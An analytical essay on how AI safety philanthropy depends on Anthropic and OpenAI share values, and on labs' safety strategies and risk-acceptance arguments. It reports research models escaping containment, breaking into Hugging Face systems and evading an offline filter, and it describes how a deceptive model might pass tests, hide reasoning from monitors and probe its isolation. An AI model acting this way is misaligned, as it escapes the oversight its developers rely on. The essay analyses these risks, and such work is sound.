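Diversifying grants doesn't protect a field from a fall in share prices when its donors all own the same shares. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe has estimated that the IPOs of Anthropic and OpenAI could add $370 billion in charitable assets, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports her estimate that this would lead to at least $37 billion a year in donations to all causes. About 5% of that yearly amount would double AI safety's 2026 funding.

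Canelakes describes the main sources of charitable money connected to Anthropic.

| Source | Approximate value | Share price used | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | $87.64 | No timetable for giving |
| Shares pledged by employees | $23 billion | $95 | Many can't sell until spring |
| Anthropic's match for those pledges | $53 billion | $95 | Depends on the share price |
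| Cofounders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | $83 | They can change their minds |

Most of this money may never reach AI safety. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund might make large donations to charities or pay particular groups of people directly. The main example is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic's own safety research will stay inside the company. Anthropic also says none of its shares in the fund will pay for lobbying or political giving, which rules out much of the work needed to win a halt. This year it has given $40 million from other money to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

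The fund's size is unusually sensitive to Anthropic's share price. It started with 5% of the company, and the board may add another 2% for every 50% the share price rises above a baseline, reportedly the $83 flotation price. If the price rose to $124.50 and the board added the full 2%, the fund would grow from about $70 billion to $148 billion. If the price halved from $83 instead, the fund would shrink to $35 billion.

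The OpenAI Foundation is in a similar position, with a 26% stake in OpenAI that Olson (2026) values at about $130 billion in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*. Much of that wealth exists only on paper, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* points out. The foundation can also appoint OpenAI's board, so it oversees the company its grants depend on.

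Coefficient Giving's main donors have an Anthropic connection too. Moskovitz and Tuna, who give through their foundation Good Ventures, were early investors in Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports that their stake had grown to roughly $500 million by 2025, when Moskovitz transferred it to charity. In November, the New York Times said the stake would now be worth billions, as quoted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). The couple's spokesman declined to name the nonprofit that holds it, so it is unclear whether it is Good Ventures. The couple can no longer profit personally, but the value of the nonprofit's assets still depends on Anthropic.

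### Are AI shares a hedge?

AI shares could still be a useful hedge if they pay off when safety work is most urgent. Suppose a boom and a slump in AI are equally likely. A funder can hold either $125 million in cash or AI shares that would be worth $200 million after a boom and $50 million after a slump. The shares are also worth $125 million on average, so which option does more good depends on how much a dollar can achieve after a boom and after a slump.

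| Good done per $1 million | Expected good from shares | Expected good from cash |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units in a boom, 1 in a slump | 225 | 187.5 |
| 1 unit in either | 125 | 125 |
| 1 unit in a boom, 2 in a slump | 150 | 187.5 |

The first row is plausible if a boom brings dangerous systems closer and leaves safety researchers short of money. The last row could be more accurate if other donors' AI shares also rise and the field lacks good projects, or people to assess them, rather than money. Because so much pledged Anthropic stock would already gain value in a boom, the next dollar probably adds more as insurance against a slump.

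A single company's shares are also a poor measure of AI progress. On November 23 the Nasdaq index rose about 6% after Nvidia's chief executive got his job back, but Anthropic's shares fell 1.4%. If a rival overtook Anthropic, dangerous AI could be as close as ever while safety donors were much poorer. A halt would probably send AI shares down just when people needed money for the research that the halt was meant to allow.

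Donors also can't spend shares until they sell them. Coefficient Giving argues that money received today is worth more than money received in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. Some employees may use donor-advised funds, accounts that give the donor an immediate tax benefit but don't have to pay charities anything in a given year.

The connection also threatens the independence of groups that check on AI companies. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of these companies increasingly depends on what investors think they are worth. Redwood Research, for example, helped to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and it relies on Coefficient Giving for much of its growth. If a group like this published a finding that cut Anthropic's share price by 10%, the $144 billion that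 Canelakes estimated for the fund, the employees' pledges and the match would fall by about $14 billion. That is eight times what AI safety funders expect to give this year, and the group's staff would be aware of the loss even if nobody threatened them.

Donors may also avoid critics of the industry. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Anthropic's staff are unlikely to give much to groups that campaign for a halt, such as MIRI and PauseAI. The head of PauseAI US has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group to serve Anthropic's interests. Transformer discloses that it gets most of its own money from Coefficient Giving. The accusation is hard to test because a funder could turn down PauseAI for other reasons. Moskovitz has also said publicly that Anthropic and its competitors "should slow down and stop racing".

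Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that it provides a large share of AI safety funding, and has asked other donors to correct for its blind spots. New donors from Anthropic could do that if they decided for themselves what to fund. If they give through Coefficient Giving, its budget will grow but the field won't gain another point of view.

Selling AI shares as soon as the rules allow would protect donors against a crash, but it wouldn't make them independent of the companies where they work or have friends. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, addresses this by refusing money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. The policy protects METR's credibility but leaves it with fewer donors to turn to if one of its main funders loses money.

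## How do AI labs bet, and who bears the loss?

The companies whose shares fund much of AI safety philanthropy also do their own safety research, and each has to choose which approaches to pursue. Their decision to build frontier AI at all is a far larger bet, and most of the people who would suffer if it went wrong have had no say in it.

### Two plans from 2023

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) said that alignment might be easy enough for existing methods to nearly suffice, solvable only with a great deal of scientific work, or so hard that nobody could build very powerful AI safely. Anthropic didn't claim to know which was true, so it planned a portfolio of research that would be useful in all three cases. Some of the research would seek better ways to train safe models, and some would seek better ways to test whether a model was safe. If alignment proved too hard, the training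 methods would fail, but the tests would provide evidence for persuading the world to stop building very powerful AI.

Andy Matuschak, a software researcher, objected that Anthropic's founders, funders and staff would all have strong incentives to speed up, and that the company had not explained how it would resist those incentives.

OpenAI made a more concentrated bet in July 2023. It promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run many copies of it to work out how to align more powerful systems. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said safety had taken second place to products. People familiar with the team told reporters that it never got the computing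 power it was promised.

The team therefore failed before anyone could find out whether its idea was right, but the idea has survived. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says the field has largely steered its progress towards self-improving AI and automated alignment researchers.

### What the labs do now

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists five goals by which the company measures itself. The first two are to solve the technical problems of AI safety and to make safety a universal practice backed by law. The company's alignment team still works on training models to behave well and on testing and overseeing them.

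Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the danger from misalignment is low. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that its models have a severe, pervasive misalignment that its staff have missed. If they do, the company considers it only "somewhat likely" that other safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. If we read "very unlikely" as 2% and "somewhat likely" as 60%, the remaining risk is 0.8%, and most of the protection comes from the low chance that the misalignment exists. Anthropic also acknowledges that models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, or may realise more often that they are being tested. Either would weaken several steps of the argument at once.

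OpenAI has changed its approach more visibly, after a series of accidents. In July 2026, one of its research models escaped from a test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. On September 20, another research model found a gap in the filtering that was supposed to keep it offline and used it to question an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

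OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on September 28, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. A safety case puts the burden on the developer to show that the work is safe enough to continue. OpenAI called it an "aspirational north star", because AI developers cannot yet match the rigour of those industries.

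OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff, in their ordinary work | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
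| Public release | Customers | Alignment, automatic filters and later investigation |

OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It now trains frontier models offline and can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If there isn't enough evidence that a model is safe, OpenAI may halt its training or cancel its release.

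These safeguards could still fail together, just as research projects that rest on the same assumption can. A deceptive and very capable model might pass alignment tests, keep its intentions out of the written reasoning that monitors read, and look for weaknesses in its isolation. In September, isolation and the automatic shutdown failed, but monitoring worked.

Google DeepMind set out its plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), which concentrates on misuse and misalignment. The plan combines training a model to behave well with monitoring and access controls that should limit the damage if the training fails. The researchers assumed that AI would continue to develop through roughly the current methods, without sudden large jumps in ability, and they favoured safeguards that the company could put in place quickly if necessary. The company's safety framework,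 updated that September, calls for safety case reviews before it releases models with certain dangerous abilities, and for some large-scale internal uses.

Each lab has diversified its safety methods, but all three focus mainly on making frontier AI safe while they continue to build it. It is less certain whether a lab would stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that such policies commonly include conditions for halting development. Anthropic had made such a commitment, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model* (2026) notes that it rolled the commitment back in February. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped while others went ahead. In August it also said that its own safeguards made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary. OpenAI has moved towards such a commitment. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki wrote that it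 would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed".

### The argument for building at the frontier

Anthropic argues for building systems it considers dangerous on the assumption that someone will build them anyway. The company calls its position "a calculated bet" that having safety-focused labs at the frontier is better than leaving it to less careful developers, in a passage that the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quotes with scorn. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), starts from the same assumption in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which describes the arrival of powerful AI as a turbulent and "inevitable" rite of passage.

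The argument can be right even if the lab's own work is dangerous. Suppose the chance of a halt is 10% without a careful lab and 5% if the lab enters. If the risk of catastrophe is 5% with a halt and 30% without one, the overall risk without the lab is 27.5%. If the lab's safety work and influence reduce the risk without a halt from 30% to 25%, the overall risk falls to 24%, so the lab should join. But if its entry also speeds up the race, and the risk without a halt falls only to 29%, the overall risk rises slightly, to 27.8%. Nobody can measure these effects to within a percentage point, and the people estimating them stand to become very rich if they conclude that the lab should join.

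In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) credits Anthropic with gaining influence over policy through its commercial success and probably improving some competitors' safety practices. But CA23 thinks Anthropic's real strategy is to race to the most capable AI it can control, pause and use its lead for alignment research, and then gamble on using a much more powerful system to take some decisive action that secures the future. CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month, which would be far too short if alignment turned out to be hard.

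Other critics object to the gamble itself. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announces a joint statement that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI escaping human control "yet races to build it first". On this view, the labs have committed everyone to one plan, in which developers solve alignment while racing, and the rest of humanity cannot opt out. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) is less hostile but reaches a related conclusion. He thinks Anthropic looks great if the problems are difficult but its methods can solve them, and that things look grim for everyone if its methods can't.

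A company also understates the cost of losing if it counts only its own losses. Suppose a training run has a 99% chance of adding $50 billion to a lab's value and a 1% chance of a disaster that destroys the lab, which is worth $1 trillion, and does $10 trillion of damage to other people. Shareholders gain an average of $39.5 billion from the run, because they can't lose more than their shares are worth. Society as a whole loses an average of about $60 billion. Both calculations are risk-neutral about money and differ only in whose losses they include. Bankman-Fried likewise exposed other people to losses when he bet with his customers' deposits.

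The lack of consent is a strong reason for someone other than the labs to set the acceptable level of risk. It doesn't by itself show that labs should stop, because a halt would also affect everyone without their consent, including sick people whom better AI might have cured.

### Kelly bets on civilization

In his 2023 essay "Kelly Bets on Civilization", the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander used the Kelly criterion to argue that AI is different from earlier technologies. He was responding to Aaronson, who had compared people worried about AI to anti-nuclear activists, whose opposition kept the world burning coal. Alexander agreed that the activists had done harm and that inventing things is usually a great bet. When an invention goes badly, civilization loses only part of what it has and can use the rest to try again. But he argued that a technology that might kill everyone stakes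 the whole bankroll, which a Kelly bettor never does, however good the odds.

Several readers thought the analogy supported the opposite conclusion. One argued that AI research is a series of separate bets, with a chess program as one and ChatGPT as another, and that a Kelly bettor who keeps winning should keep raising the stakes. This is a good argument for developing AI in small steps while a failure would still be recoverable. It no longer applies at the first system whose failure would be unrecoverable, and success with weaker systems may not reveal which system that is.

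Another reader replied that a gambler can leave the casino, but if one lab gives up AI, the others will keep developing it. A third said the choice depends on the odds, and that giving up AI over a one-in-a-million danger would be foolish if nuclear war were far more likely to destroy civilization.

The third objection identifies a real gap, because Kelly's rule, like Peters's, rejects a one-in-a-million chance of ruin just as it rejects a 50% chance. Alexander's distinction between losing some and losing all explains why success with other technologies is weak evidence that we should go ahead with AI, but it doesn't establish how small the danger must be before we should.

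### How much risk would people accept?

The economist Charles Jones tried to calculate an acceptable level of extinction risk in "The A.I. Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk". In his simplest model, people use AI for as long as they like and then stop, keeping the wealth it has brought them. While they use it, their consumption grows by 10% a year, but they face a 1% risk of extinction each year.

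Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. A 1% risk of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, and 10% growth more than makes up for it. But as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them relative to staying alive. They should stop accepting that risk for 10% growth when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon they reach that point depends on η, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses value.

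| η | Years of using AI | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, they should never start, whatever the value of η.

The first row and the Kelly criterion in Alexander's essay both use a logarithm, but they treat total loss differently. Under the Kelly criterion, total loss is infinitely bad, whereas Jones gives extinction a value of zero, a finite loss that a large enough gain can outweigh.

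With η above 1, extra wealth can raise people's welfare only up to a limit. On the same figures, even instant and infinite wealth would justify a one-off extinction risk of at most 14% if η is 2, or 8% if it is 3. With logarithmic utility, where η is 1, infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certainty.

Longer lives raise the extinction risk people would accept much more than extra wealth does, because an added year of life can be as good as the years before it. Suppose people have a 1% chance of dying each year and also discount the future by 1% a year. Their remaining life is then worth 50 years in today's value. If AI halved the death rate, it would be worth about 67. They would accept up to a 25% risk of extinction for this, even if they became no richer. In Jones's fuller model, the acceptable risk is also around a quarter or more when AI halves mortality.

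This is the most serious argument against forbidding any risk of extinction, but it compares using AI now only with never using it, and people could also wait. If the risk today is 25%, and ten years of safety research would cut it to 5%, waiting is worth 61 years and going ahead now is worth 50, even counting those who would die in the meantime. With a 10% risk today, waiting ten years is worthwhile only if it brings the risk below about 7%.

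These sums also count only people who are already alive. Someone who cares about later generations should accept less risk, because extinction would prevent them from ever living, whereas a delay would deprive only some of them of AI's benefits. Jones imagines one decision-maker who weighs everybody's interests and knows the odds, but in reality several labs make their own estimates, and any of them can go ahead.

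### The most optimistic lab

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the problem this creates in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). They imagined scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV and must each decide whether to publish the discovery. All of them want to do good, but they judge the benefits and dangers differently. If each acts on their own judgement, the most optimistic scientist decides for everyone, since it takes only one of them to make the discovery public. The more scientists there are, the more likely one of them is to misjudge the benefits or dangers and publish when they shouldn't.

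The same could happen with five labs each considering a dangerous step, such as letting AI systems design their successors without human review. Suppose the step is equally likely to do one unit of good or one unit of harm, and each lab's estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 unit. If the step is harmful, a single lab has a 16% chance of wrongly judging it good. With five labs, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 58%.

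| Rule for the five labs | Chance they take a good step | Chance they take a harmful step | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts if its estimate is above 0 | Over 99.9% | 58% | 0.21 |
| Each acts only if its estimate is above 1.15 | 95% | 8% | 0.43 |
| They act only if most estimates are above 0 | 97% | 3% | 0.47 |

Either of the last two rules doubles the average value. So even a lab that is risk-neutral about value should require more than its own favourable estimate before acting, because the lab that acts will usually be one that has overestimated the benefits. This bias is much like the optimizer's curse in choosing grants. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in the labs' position share their evidence and defer to the group to some extent. They give the same advice to anyone who could block a good project single-handedly.

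A lab can fairly argue that its own restraint would achieve little if its rivals have already taken the same step, but that argument isn't available to the first lab to take a new step. A group decision made only by labs can't correct a mistake they all share, and it leaves out most of the people at risk.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want labs to agree on capability limits and to pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. They say OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that shared rules would keep cautious labs from being left behind. But they haven't said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Labs that coordinate may also face legal trouble. According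 to TechSpot, Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down has already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.
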